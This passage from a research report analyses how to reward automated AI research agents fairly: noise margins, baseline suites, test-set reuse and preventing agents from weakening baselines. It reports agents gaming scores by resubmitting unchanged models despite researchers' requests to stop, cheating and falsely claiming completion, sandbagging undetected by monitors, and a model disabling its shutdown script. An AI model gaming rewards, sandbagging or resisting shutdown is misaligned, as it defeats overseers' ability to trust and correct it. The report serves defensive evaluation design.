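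In the running example, if the new scores for the agent's method and DPO have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.02, their difference has a standard error of 0.028. To ensure that a method exactly as good as DPO would pass only 5% of the time, the margin must be 1.645 standard errors, or 0.047, so the agent's gain of 0.02 would earn no reward.

Testing both methods on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 10% of the questions, the margin drops to about 0.024 on 470 questions. With 1,500 questions it is about 0.013, and a method that is truly 0.02 better would pass about four times in five. Variation between seeds increases these margins, so the evaluator should average over several seeds. The margin also needs to be larger if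 many agents submit winners, since one in twenty methods that are only equally good would pass by chance.

Subtracting the margin from the gain, rather than just checking that the gain exceeds it, also avoids a smaller version of the original problem, because a method that barely passes, probably with some luck, earns very little.

New test questions may be scarce. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to get more from a limited pool of questions that the search has never used. The evaluator freezes the candidate methods, then repeatedly splits the pool in two, using one part to choose a candidate and the other to score it. The evaluator then averages the scores and calculates a confidence interval.

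The evaluator should apply the margin at the end of the search. *RRSI* (2026), a system that improves the software around an AI agent, instead applies one at every step. In coding tasks, it accepts a change whose gain is within the noise tolerance only if the change also lowers cost or adds something structurally new. Hu and Tang found that stricter acceptance rules had no benefit over whole runs. When the loop had to confirm each winner on a separate half of its 16 questions, it ended 1.6 points below a loop that accepted any apparent improvement, although this difference could be chance. A conventional significance test at each step lowered scores on question sorting by 7 to 12 points because the loop rejected too many real improvements. An agent can therefore follow noisy scores while it searches, as long as the evaluator doesn't reward them.

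### Agents that exploit the noise

Agents have already exploited chance variation in test scores. In an extreme case from the April study by Wen and colleagues, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when agents were allowed about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and kept using the same tricks.

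The agents that resubmitted unchanged models in the August study were exploiting noise in a simpler way. One of them called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that it was rational, which is true under a rule that counts the best score. With a standard error of 0.02, the best of ten runs of a model exactly as good as DPO would score about 0.03 above DPO, more than the gain in the running example. The re-runs did little damage in the August study, since only one reached the top three on its leaderboard and its method was already effective.

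Resubmission dominated an entire run in one of three automated alignment projects that Arcadia Impact described in August 2026. In each project, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard and made up to a couple of hundred submissions. The agents in this run had to collect evidence for the claim that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers, and write a blog post arguing for it. Language models judged the posts. The agents soon noticed that one part of the judging process could give the same text 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another, so they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed.

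The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed how the judges' scores counted, and supplied a draft by a human researcher. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. Agents in a second run, which used a different Claude model, did the same. The task told agents to argue for a fixed conclusion, which may have encouraged them to treat it as a game, but the scoring rule alone gave them enough reason to resubmit.

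Arcadia Impact's other runs show how such behaviour can go unnoticed or disappear. In one, agents had to teach a model sets of invented associations without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. But when the team paused agents and asked about their goals, one said it was submitting near-identical versions because only its best result would count, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. In the remaining run, agents reached the maximum score immediately and then designed harder tests for themselves. With nothing to gain from another submission, they did the most useful research of the three projects, and a repeat had a similar result.

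Some research systems choose experiments by their test results by design. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments in which the one with the best training and validation results also had the best test result. Agent Laboratory picked that experiment 78.5% of the time. When the researchers reversed only the order of the test scores, the figure fell to 43.5%. For The AI Scientist v2, it fell from 82% to 31.5%. That system also picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49% of cases, which it had never done before the reversal.

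A finished paper rarely reveals this kind of selection. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for it in 200 projects, half of which had it. The model was right 53.5% of the time with the paper alone and 70% when it also had the logs and code. An evaluator should therefore count attempts from its own records rather than rely on the agent's account.

### Learning from a reward that is usually zero

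A strict reference leaves most attempts with no credit, so an agent trained with reinforcement learning has little to learn from. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If every attempt in a group earns zero, every advantage is also zero, and the agent learns nothing from that group. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) notes that a pass-or-fail reward also gives no signal when every attempt passes.

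*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case. Under a pass-or-fail reward, only 21 of 6,000 answers passed, though some failing answers met about 90% of the weighted criteria. The answers came in groups of six, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups had no passing answer and gave the model no training signal. Graded rewards gave 62% of answers some credit. An AAR would face a milder version of this problem. If 2% of its methods beat the suite and training compares them in groups of eight, about 85% of the groups will contain no winner.

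The problem arises only when the reward retrains the agent. The reward didn't retrain the agents in the August study, and the evaluator gave them a separate score for each benchmark they were optimizing. They would have lost no information under a strict rule for credit if they had kept receiving those scores.

Letting credit go negative below the reference, an obvious fix for reinforcement learning, makes the reference irrelevant under GRPO. Changing the reference from 0.52 to 0.73 shifts every reward on the task by the same amount and stretches them all by the same factor, and GRPO's standardization removes both changes. An agent would therefore learn the same thing whether the evaluator measured credit from DPO's score or from the untrained model's.

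The reference affects learning only if the reward function changes shape at the reference score. One compromise gives up to 0.1 for progress from the untrained model's score to the best baseline's, and up to another 0.9 for progress from there to a perfect score. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones, omitting the margin for simplicity.

| Method's score | Pass or fail | Headroom above 0.73, or zero | Graded, steeper above 0.73 |
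|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The graded rule has a weakness under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When no method in a group beats DPO, the division magnifies the small differences in reward, so training pushes the agent towards the best of these methods as hard as it would towards one that beat DPO. Leaving out the division keeps the push small when the differences are small.

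*Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses reference scores that change with the agent's results. Its developers found that fixed limits could give very different programs nearly the same reward, so they base each reward on where a score falls between the 16th-best and the best so far. If those scores were 0.71 and 0.75, a method scoring 0.73 would earn 0.5. This keeps the reward informative as the agent improves, but the best attempt gets full marks even if a prompt would beat it, so the approach is better suited to training than to deciding who gets credit.

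Graded rewards don't guarantee better research either. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose ideas for training language models, and rewarded it based on how well each idea worked. The average reward rose but the best result didn't, because the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement. If those ideas had been in the suite, the model would have received no reward for repeating them. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would then have found better ideas or just stopped learning.

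A reference that is almost impossible to beat may also encourage cheating, because models cheat more on tasks they can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Reporting that nothing beat the suite should leave an agent no worse off than submitting a dubious winner. A small fixed reward for a reproducible negative result would help.

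### New ideas against mature methods

A new approach often loses to an old one that researchers have refined for years, so a strict suite could end work on the new approach before researchers have had time to improve it. Matched tuning removes only part of this disadvantage, because the old approach still benefits from years of work on its software and standard settings.

Deciding which ideas to try can be separate from deciding which to reward. In a second experiment, Si and colleagues used a search that built only on ideas that had beaten the baseline, but it initially spent half of each round on entirely new ones and reduced that share over time. The search raised a small model's maths accuracy from a baseline of 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course had reached 68.8% on the same task, so the choice of reference matters. The search closed 41% of the gap to a perfect score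 when measured from the baseline, but only 2% when measured from the student's result.

Assigning research directions also protects variety. In the April study, nine agents that each started with a different direction improved faster and reached a higher score than nine that chose for themselves. The agents that chose for themselves soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own predictions. Wen and colleagues also point out that a promising idea can score badly for a trivial reason, such as unstable training. An agent that reads the training logs can fix this, while a search that uses only the final score might abandon the direction.

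Someone still has to judge which losing ideas deserve more time. The suite only prevents an unproven idea from earning the same credit as a method that works.

### Research that aims at understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends starting with prompting, probing or reading the model's reasoning, and turning to complicated methods only when these fail. In December 2025 it called this approach "method minimalism". In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down during a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more, and added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time, so the researchers didn't need to examine its internals.

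The approach allows work on internals. The team's main example of success is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When researchers used steering to suppress that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than ordinary steering.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach judges interpretability by the wrong standard. Improving understanding of a model is a different achievement from improving a practical result. Researchers who study internals have to do extra work, yet they compete with black-box methods that don't require it. Work then survives if it improves the metric, even if it explains nothing. The essay recommends committing to one goal or the other.

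This is a good objection to using one suite for everything. It would be a mistake to reject a discovery about how models represent honesty just because a prompt makes them more honest. The DeepMind team makes a similar distinction, asking for baselines when the contribution is a method and for non-trivial predictions when it is an insight. The suite for explanations therefore compares predictions and contains no system prompt. It would also catch the problem in the essay's main example, a system that describes a model's activations in words but may invent thoughts, because invented thoughts shouldn't help anyone predict what the model does next.

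The essay's concern about incentives is harder to address. If agents are rewarded more for improving a metric than for explaining a model, they will do less explaining, even if each suite is fair. A developer would have to set aside money for research on understanding models and accept that much of it won't produce useful results soon.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues for such spending. Potts was answering sceptics in general, some months before DeepMind described its approach. He argues that fields such as neural networks looked like dead ends before they became dominant, so it is better to judge individual claims than to dismiss a whole area. But he concedes that safety gains so far seem to have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and careful software design. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its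 behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. Asked to assess a model's risks today, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing and invest in interpretability for the long term. Mandatory baselines fit his reliance on testing, but the long-term interpretability work needs funding that doesn't depend on them.

### Alignment work without a score

No suite can cover work that has no reliable score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the most important alignment research is like this, including judging how well a test result predicts a model's behaviour in deployment and combining many results into an overall judgment of safety. Human reviewers make systematic mistakes on such tasks, so work they rate above a baseline could just be more persuasive. Optimizing for their approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend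 to miss.

Combining results is difficult even when each one is correct. Suppose ten agents each beat a full suite, and each result has an independent 10% chance of being misleading about real deployment. The chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way when it recognizes a test. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, all ten results could be misleading 5% of the time. Adding baselines wouldn't reduce that risk, since every baseline's score depends on the same assumption.

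Bowkis and colleagues see two main routes to training agents for such work, and both have unsolved problems. One is to train on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also make it better at designing new ones. A baseline suite could compare the agent's predictions with those of a plainly prompted model and a trivial predictor that always gives the average result. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, an agent could beat both baselines and still design bad tests.

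The other route is to break a hard judgment into parts that people can check more easily. Some of those parts will still need judgment, and existing schemes have no good way to recombine answers that share the same uncertainties. Bowkis and colleagues suggest one task in this area that could be scored usefully. One agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent uses them to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The obvious baseline is a summary of the same length from a single prompt.

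## Keeping the suite current

A baseline suite goes out of date as developers release new models, researchers publish better simple methods, and benchmark scores approach the maximum. If the suite isn't updated, agents eventually earn credit for beating baselines that no developer would still use.

### How a suite ages

Baseline scores are specific to the target model. In the studies described earlier, the best honesty prompt differed between two Qwen models, and random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's maths score while lowering Llama-3.1-8B's. An evaluator that switches to a new target therefore has to tune and score every comparator again.

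Credit earned on one model doesn't transfer to another either. In the August AAR study, Chen and colleagues ran the same ten-part safety audit on two larger models. The best submission that passed every gate scored 21.6 on GLM-4-32B and 38.7 on Qwen2.5-72B. Each score is relative to that model's starting point, so the difference doesn't show that the agents did better work on the second model.

Improving a method can also change a ranking. For example, SAE steering came close to the published LoRA score after researchers improved its labels and tuning.

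Saturation is easier to detect. The August study used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. The ceiling left room to improve, and the floor excluded benchmarks where the model might lack the ability being tested. Chen and colleagues also required at least 25 independently graded samples, and they counted a scenario once even if a program had generated many questions from it. Twenty-five is a low minimum, since a score of 0.5 on 25 pass-or-fail samples has a standard error of 0.10.

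The 0.9 ceiling matters more as models improve. On 200 questions, a comparator that scores 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02 and leaves only 0.10 of headroom. A measurement error of that size therefore shifts an agent's credit by about 0.2. A suite should apply the ceiling to its best comparator as well as to the untrained model. If the untrained model scores 0.60 and a prompt scores 0.95, the benchmark passes the August rule but leaves an agent only 0.05 of headroom.

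Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need to be curated again for each model as tasks become easier. Their two larger runs already needed a new scoring formula. The untrained models were close to the safest rating on most of the ten dimensions, so a method could easily fail to improve one of them, which would make the geometric mean zero. The researchers instead took the geometric mean over only the dimensions that improved and multiplied it by the share of dimensions that improved. A method that closes 30% of the headroom on nine dimensions and none on the tenth scores 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27.

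### Updating the comparators

The most basic update is to rerun the whole suite, with new tuning, on each new target model. By the earlier estimate, six comparators take 69 GPU-hours per alignment failure, so ten failures would take 690 GPU-hours, or about $2,070 at $3 an hour. That is cheap enough to rerun the suite on a schedule, which would also catch changes in software.

The suite needs a rule for admitting new methods, or it will grow with every published method. A reasonable rule is to admit a method if it is simple and someone other than its inventor has replicated it. The complexity ratings from the August study could help judge simplicity. They run from 1 to 100, and a standard recipe with one extra component scores no more than 35.

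AI agents can also help with replication. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), one agent searched for a good model using a validation set. Another agent condensed the winning strategy into a short prompt, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that prompt and the training data alone. Across eight datasets, 32 tokens were largely enough for this. One recipe for training a language model still worked when cut to 16 tokens but failed at 8.

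The researchers then gave the searching agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. Gains that depended on quirks of that data disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them. The test flagged every model that had exploited the data, along with 9% of those that hadn't. A very short prompt works only if the fresh agent already knows the standard techniques, so a truly new method might fail the test. That is acceptable for admission to a baseline suite, since such a method isn't yet established.

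The August study also offers a way to find candidates. Before each search, four "librarian" agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed earlier work. One covered general safety training, another methods for the specific failure, and the other two covered the failure's causes and measurement, as well as recent related research. For every method, they recorded the main idea, the training objective, and a step-by-step recipe with settings.

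The research agents could add to the survey during a run. One agent working on sycophancy added a self-distillation recipe based on papers from 2025 and 2026, including its learning rate and LoRA settings. An entry this detailed is nearly ready to run as a baseline. Chen and colleagues used the survey only as a source of ideas. An evaluator could also commission a survey every few months and tune the entries that meet the admission rule.

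Each change to the suite should create a numbered version, and every credit should be reported with its version number. In the running example, the agent's method scores 0.75 and DPO scores 0.73, which gives a credit of 0.07 before any margin for noise. If version 2 adds a self-distillation recipe that scores 0.76, the recomputed credit is zero. A developer choosing a method today needs the new figure. A reward already used to train the agent should stand, because the recipe wasn't in the suite when the agent did the work.

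If the evaluator adds the agent's own method to the suite, it has to leave that method out when it recomputes the agent's old credit, because otherwise the method would have to outperform itself.

### Records as targets

Some contests update their targets automatically. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Each record becomes the next time to beat. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

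Much of this progress came from existing techniques. According to one classification of the records, made with the help of Claude Code, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas added a further factor of 3.0, and newly invented ones a factor of 1.6. Because these factors multiply, shares are measured on a log scale, where borrowed techniques account for about 55% of the total speedup. A regular literature survey might have put many of these techniques in a baseline suite before an agent could earn credit for them.

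Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the records up to May 2025 into 19 tasks. Each task gives an agent one record's code and asks it to match the next record. The score is

fraction of speedup recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If the old record is ten minutes and the next is six, an agent that reaches eight has recovered half the speedup. Zhao and colleagues reran the human records on their own hardware to make the times comparable. They also left out one record whose entire speedup came from upgrading PyTorch, the software library used for training. A baseline suite needs the same care, because an agent shouldn't earn credit for running its method on newer software than the baseline.

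The agents in that study struggled even with detailed hints, but they ran on models from early 2025 or earlier. A year later, agents were setting records on the speedrun's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps in May, compared with a human best of 2,990.

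By August the human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* scores 153 agent runs by how much of the gap they closed between a 3,290-step baseline and that record. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, took 2,726 steps and closed 82%. The record-setting result from May would have closed 52%.

A record can also be partly due to luck. In July 2026, researchers ran six expensive agent searches starting from the speedrun's 78th record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to improve on it, but neither gain held up when retested. If an evaluator had accepted one of these times as the next target, later agents would have had to beat a lucky measurement. Evaluators should therefore rerun each new record with fresh random seeds before comparing later results against it.

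### When an agent's result becomes the next comparator

Speedruns could also serve as training environments for research agents. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) suggests a positive reward when a model beats the last record. If the agent's own result then becomes the record, the agent may be able to earn more reward by revealing an improvement in stages.

Suppose an agent can raise a score from 0.50 to 0.75 and is rewarded for the fraction of headroom it closes. If it submits the whole gain at once, it earns 0.25/0.50 = 0.50. If it first submits a version that scores 0.625, it earns 0.125/0.50 = 0.25. That version becomes the comparator, and the agent earns another 0.125/0.375 = 0.33 for the final method. The total is 0.58 for the same final result, because the second gain is divided by a smaller headroom.

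| Credit rule | One step | Two equal steps | Five equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Headroom closed | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Headroom closed, after subtracting a margin of 0.024 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Logarithm of the remaining error | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pass or fail | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The best run in Prime Intellect's table shows how large the effect could be. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and finished at 2,726 after 8.7 days. Measured from the original baseline, the final result closes 0.82 of the gap to the human record. If the 24-hour result had become the new comparator, the agent would have earned 0.41 for the first part and 0.69 for the second. The total of 1.10 is more than the 1.00 it would have earned for matching the human record in one step.

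A logarithmic rule removes this advantage:

credit = ln((1 − reference) / (1 − new score))

Under the logarithmic rule, raising a score from 0.50 to 0.75 halves the remaining error and earns a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, however many steps it takes. Raising a score from 0.98 to 0.99 also halves the error and earns the same reward, even though it takes only two more correct answers on a 200-question test. The rule is therefore safe only well below saturation.

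The margin for noise proposed earlier also discourages splitting, since the evaluator subtracts it from every submission. With a margin of 0.024, an agent still earns slightly more by submitting its gain in two steps than in one, but much less in five. Another solution is to keep the reference fixed within each version of the suite and reward an agent only for improving on its own best credit so far. The agent in the example would then earn 0.25 for each half of its gain.

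Pass-or-fail credit gives the strongest incentive to split one improvement into several smaller ones. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each accepted change became the comparator for the next. A small Qwen model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, and the researchers tested each change on the same 2,000 examples. They accepted an average of 13.0 changes per run when any apparent gain was enough, and 3.2 under their own stricter rule, REUSE. The final improvement was almost the same, at 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points respectively. Pass-or-fail credit would therefore have given about four times as much credit under the looser rule for the same progress.

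About 19% of promotions under the looser rule brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples, while none of REUSE's promotions failed this test. These false improvements did little harm to the final classifier here, but they would be a serious problem if each promotion earned a reward.

### The ratchet effect and withheld findings

Economists call a related problem the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good results lead to higher targets. Martin Weitzman modelled it in 1980 in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. Suppose a worker earns a bonus b for each unit above the target, and the planner then raises the next target by a share λ of the excess. At an interest rate r per period, an extra unit of output today is worth only

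b / (1 + λ/r)

once the worker counts the bonuses lost to higher targets. If λ is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the worker keeps a sixth of the bonus.

Unlike factory output, a research method doesn't have to be produced again once it's discovered. A single agent rewarded by plain differences therefore loses nothing by revealing its whole gain at once. With several agents, the incentive is less clear. Posting a finding raises the target for everyone and gives rivals a better starting point, so an agent might withhold it. But if a rival finds the same thing first, the agent that waited gets no reward for it.

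The August study gives a rough idea of how much secrecy could hurt results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum and leaderboard from a sycophancy run, the best score over the first 150 methods fell from 23.3% of the headroom to 17.1%.

That comparison used one run per condition, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than these six points. In the same experiment, agents without internet access but with a literature review prepared in advance reached 29.4%, outscoring the agents with every tool. Losing internet access is unlikely to have helped, so chance probably explains much of the variation. Removing the forum may have lowered performance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

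An evaluator can reduce the incentive to hide findings by rewarding the whole team for its best final method, measured against a fixed reference. An agent then gets more credit if it shares what it finds. Team rewards can encourage some agents to do less, so the evaluator might add a bonus for agents whose work others build on. The forum in the August study stored a copy of the code with each result, which would make this reuse easier to trace.

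### Test questions that wear out

A hidden test set also becomes less reliable with use, even if no agent ever reads its questions. Every score contains a little information about the questions, so an agent that uses scores to choose its next method gradually adapts to that particular sample.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes limiting what scores reveal by giving a participant a new score only when a submission beats that participant's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the best error rate so far is 0.30 and the margin is 0.02. If the next submission has an error rate of 0.29, the participant receives 0.30 again. If its error rate is 0.275, the participant receives 0.28, because the mechanism rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of 0.02.

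The limit works because error can fall by 0.02 at most 50 times between 1 and 0, so an agent receives few new scores however many methods it submits. Blum and Hardt proved that the worst-case error in the scores grows very slowly with the number of submissions. They also compared the Ladder with the ordinary scoring system used by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. In a simulated attack, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values, while Kaggle's quickly became unreliable. On submissions from a real Kaggle contest, the two systems produced nearly the same ranking.

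The proof guarantees little on small tests. With 200 questions and 150 submissions, it allows an error of more than 0.5 whatever step size the evaluator chooses. The Ladder would still make it harder to benefit from resubmitting an unchanged model, since a small lucky gain would return the old score, but a large enough one would still raise it.

Hiding scores may not slow the agents down much. Bertran and colleagues told research agents only whether each model had improved on the best so far, and these agents did at least as well as agents that received full scores. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 submissions, the researchers could guarantee accuracy to within 2.4 percentage points for the first accepted model and 4.7 for the seventh. With 200 examples, the margins would be 12 and 23 points by the same formula.

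Ordinary reuse also seems to do less damage than the worst-case theory allows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared tuning on test data with tuning on separate validation data, using 36,000 trained models. Tuning on the test data inflated scores in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but it didn't change which model would have topped a leaderboard. Those experiments used random search, so the result may not hold for agents that deliberately exploit noise.

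Separate scores for several benchmarks, like those in the August study, make the problem harder. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder's protection can weaken when feedback covers many criteria, because a submission can set a new best in many ways.

Allouah and Duchi attacked four collections of language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. When the attacker received task scores for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, its final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. The rate was 49% when the attacker received only new records in the overall score. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than the roughly 150 methods in a typical August search. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary research would have this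 problem.

Agents working in parallel need more test data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five agents with separate Ladders would need about five times as many examples as one, so a team should share a single record of its best score.

For credit, the evaluator can reveal even less. Under REUSE, the agent develops methods on separate data and learns from the test set only whether a candidate replaced the current best. Sun and colleagues count all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current comparison and divide the allowed chance of error among them. If the agent submits one candidate per round, the error allowed in round t after p promotions is

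δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

where α is the allowed chance of any false promotion during the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p promotions could have fallen among the earlier rounds. As t and p grow, δ shrinks and a candidate needs stronger evidence.

This gives the evaluator a way to judge when a test set is no longer useful. Suppose α is 5% and, on 10% of the questions, exactly one of the two methods is right. By the researchers' approximation, a 200-question test can reliably detect a gain of about 7 points in the first round. By the tenth round, after two promotions, the threshold is about 12 points. Methods that differ on only 10% of the questions can't be more than 10 points apart, so the test can no longer reliably detect any gain. With 2,000 questions, the threshold is about 2.3 points in the first round and 3.8 in the tenth. Once the smallest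 detectable gain is larger than the improvements agents are making, the evaluator needs new questions.

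## Preventing agents from weakening the baselines

Even an up-to-date baseline suite gives an agent too much credit if the agent can lower the baselines' scores, because its own method then looks better by comparison. An agent that runs the baselines itself decides how long to train them, which settings to try and which results to report.

### Neglect, selection and degradation

Baseline sandbagging has three degrees. Neglect means running a baseline carelessly, for example with default settings, while tuning the new method. Selection means choosing a weak baseline when a stronger one is available. Degradation means making a baseline worse, for example by changing its code or the conditions it runs under.

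An agent can weaken a baseline through neglect, without hostile intent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a comparison biased if the new method gets extensive tuning and the baseline keeps its default settings, a mistake that human authors often make. An agent rewarded for its margin over the baseline has no reason to spend its budget on the baseline, so evaluators should expect neglect by default.

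An agent may also select baselines out of habit, since it may know older methods better than the newest ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers with little guidance. One of the three main failures they found was experiments that were too narrow, such as tests on a single small dataset and a single model. An agent that works this narrowly may unintentionally leave out a strong competing method. Luo and colleagues found no sign that their two systems preferred datasets where the systems' own methods did well.

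Weakened baselines are a practical concern in kernel tasks, where an agent writes a faster version of a small GPU program. The score is the reference program's running time divided by the new one's, so making the reference take 10% longer raises the score by 10%. The test software in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) therefore restores the required settings before it times the reference, and rejects code that alters the reference or the timer.

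As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often agents weaken their baselines. The closest, *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 models on 38 tasks without telling them to cheat or warning them not to. In one task, the agent reports how far its method for classifying banking questions beats baselines that it configures itself. A fair comparison gives an advantage of about zero. Changing one line to switch the baseline to a weak preset raises the advantage to about 0.15, and the scorer that the agent can use doesn't check for this. A separate evaluator reruns the baselines with fair settings and flags any that the agent set up badly.

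The study gives no separate cheating rate for this task. Models cheated in 30.5% of runs across the 20 tasks that resemble a research project, but that figure includes other kinds of cheating, such as training on test data. The task may also have given the agents little reason to cheat, since the weak preset provides only half of the 0.3 advantage needed to pass. Huang and colleagues dropped the task from their later experiments because they had set the pass mark on the wrong scale.

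Other evidence is more general. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) put seven models in scenarios where finishing the task conflicted with research integrity, and found problems in 34.2% of 231 runs. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025) reported that models told to underperform on machine-learning research tasks could do so undetected by simple monitors.

### What a point off the comparator is worth

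If the evaluator fixes the baseline's score before the search begins, the agent can earn more reward only by raising its own method's score.

If the agent also produces b, it can earn more by lowering b. When credit is the plain difference s − b, a point off b is worth exactly as much as a point on s. Under headroom closed, credit is (s − b) / (1 − b). Adding a small amount ε to s raises credit by ε / (1 − b), while taking ε off b raises it by about ε(1 − s) / (1 − b)². Dividing the second gain by the first gives

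value of a point off b, relative to a point on s = (1 − s) / (1 − b)

In the running example, the agent's method scores 0.75 and DPO scores 0.73, so the ratio is 0.25/0.27, or 0.93. Weakening DPO is almost as valuable as improving the method and probably much easier, because the agent only has to run DPO less carefully instead of discovering a better method.

The table shows how the agent's credit for the same method, which scores 0.75, changes with how well the agent runs DPO. It leaves out the margin for noise.

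| DPO score in the agent's run | DPO is the only comparator | Ordinary fine-tuning (0.71) is also in the suite | The evaluator's own DPO run (0.73) is also in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Using the best comparator as the reference limits the damage, because the fine-tune becomes the reference once DPO falls below 0.71. But this helps only if the agent can't weaken the fine-tune too.

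The incentive matters most when the credit retrains the agent. In reinforcement learning, "baseline" has a different meaning: it is a number subtracted from every reward to make learning less noisy. Ronald Williams showed in 1992 that subtracting such a number doesn't change the average direction of learning, provided that it doesn't depend on the action. If π(a) is the probability of action a and R(a) is its reward, the average update is

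Σ π(a) × (R(a) − b) × ∇log π(a)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Since π(a) × ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), the terms containing b add up to −b × ∇(Σ π(a)). The probabilities always sum to 1, so this gradient is zero and b drops out. If b varies with the action, the terms become −Σ b(a) × ∇π(a), which generally isn't zero. Training then makes actions with a low b more likely.

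When the agent runs a comparator itself, the baseline b depends on the agent's actions. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and its method scores 0.75 each time, while its DPO runs score anywhere from 0.70 to 0.73. With a fixed reference, all eight attempts receive the same credit, so they give GRPO no training signal. If the reference is the agent's own DPO score, credit varies only with how badly DPO did, and training favours whatever the agent was doing when DPO scored lowest. Chance differences in the DPO scores cancel out over many groups, but the effect of carelessness remains, so an agent could learn to neglect its comparators without ever reasoning about them.

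A similar problem arises in workplaces. Edward Lazear argued in 1989 that workers whose pay depends on outperforming colleagues can gain either by working harder or by sabotaging them. A larger pay gap between winners and losers encourages both, so a firm may do better with more equal pay. By the same reasoning, pass-or-fail credit gives an agent the strongest incentive to weaken a baseline that scores close to its own method. If the method scores 0.75 and DPO scores 0.76, lowering DPO's score by 0.02 moves the agent from no credit to full credit. Rewards that rise more gradually would reduce this incentive. An evaluator can also deny the agent any access to the baselines, whereas a firm can rarely keep workers away from their rivals.

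### Comparators that the agent never touches

The best defence is for the evaluator to run every baseline and freeze the scores before the agent starts its search, so that the agent can't change the baseline score b.

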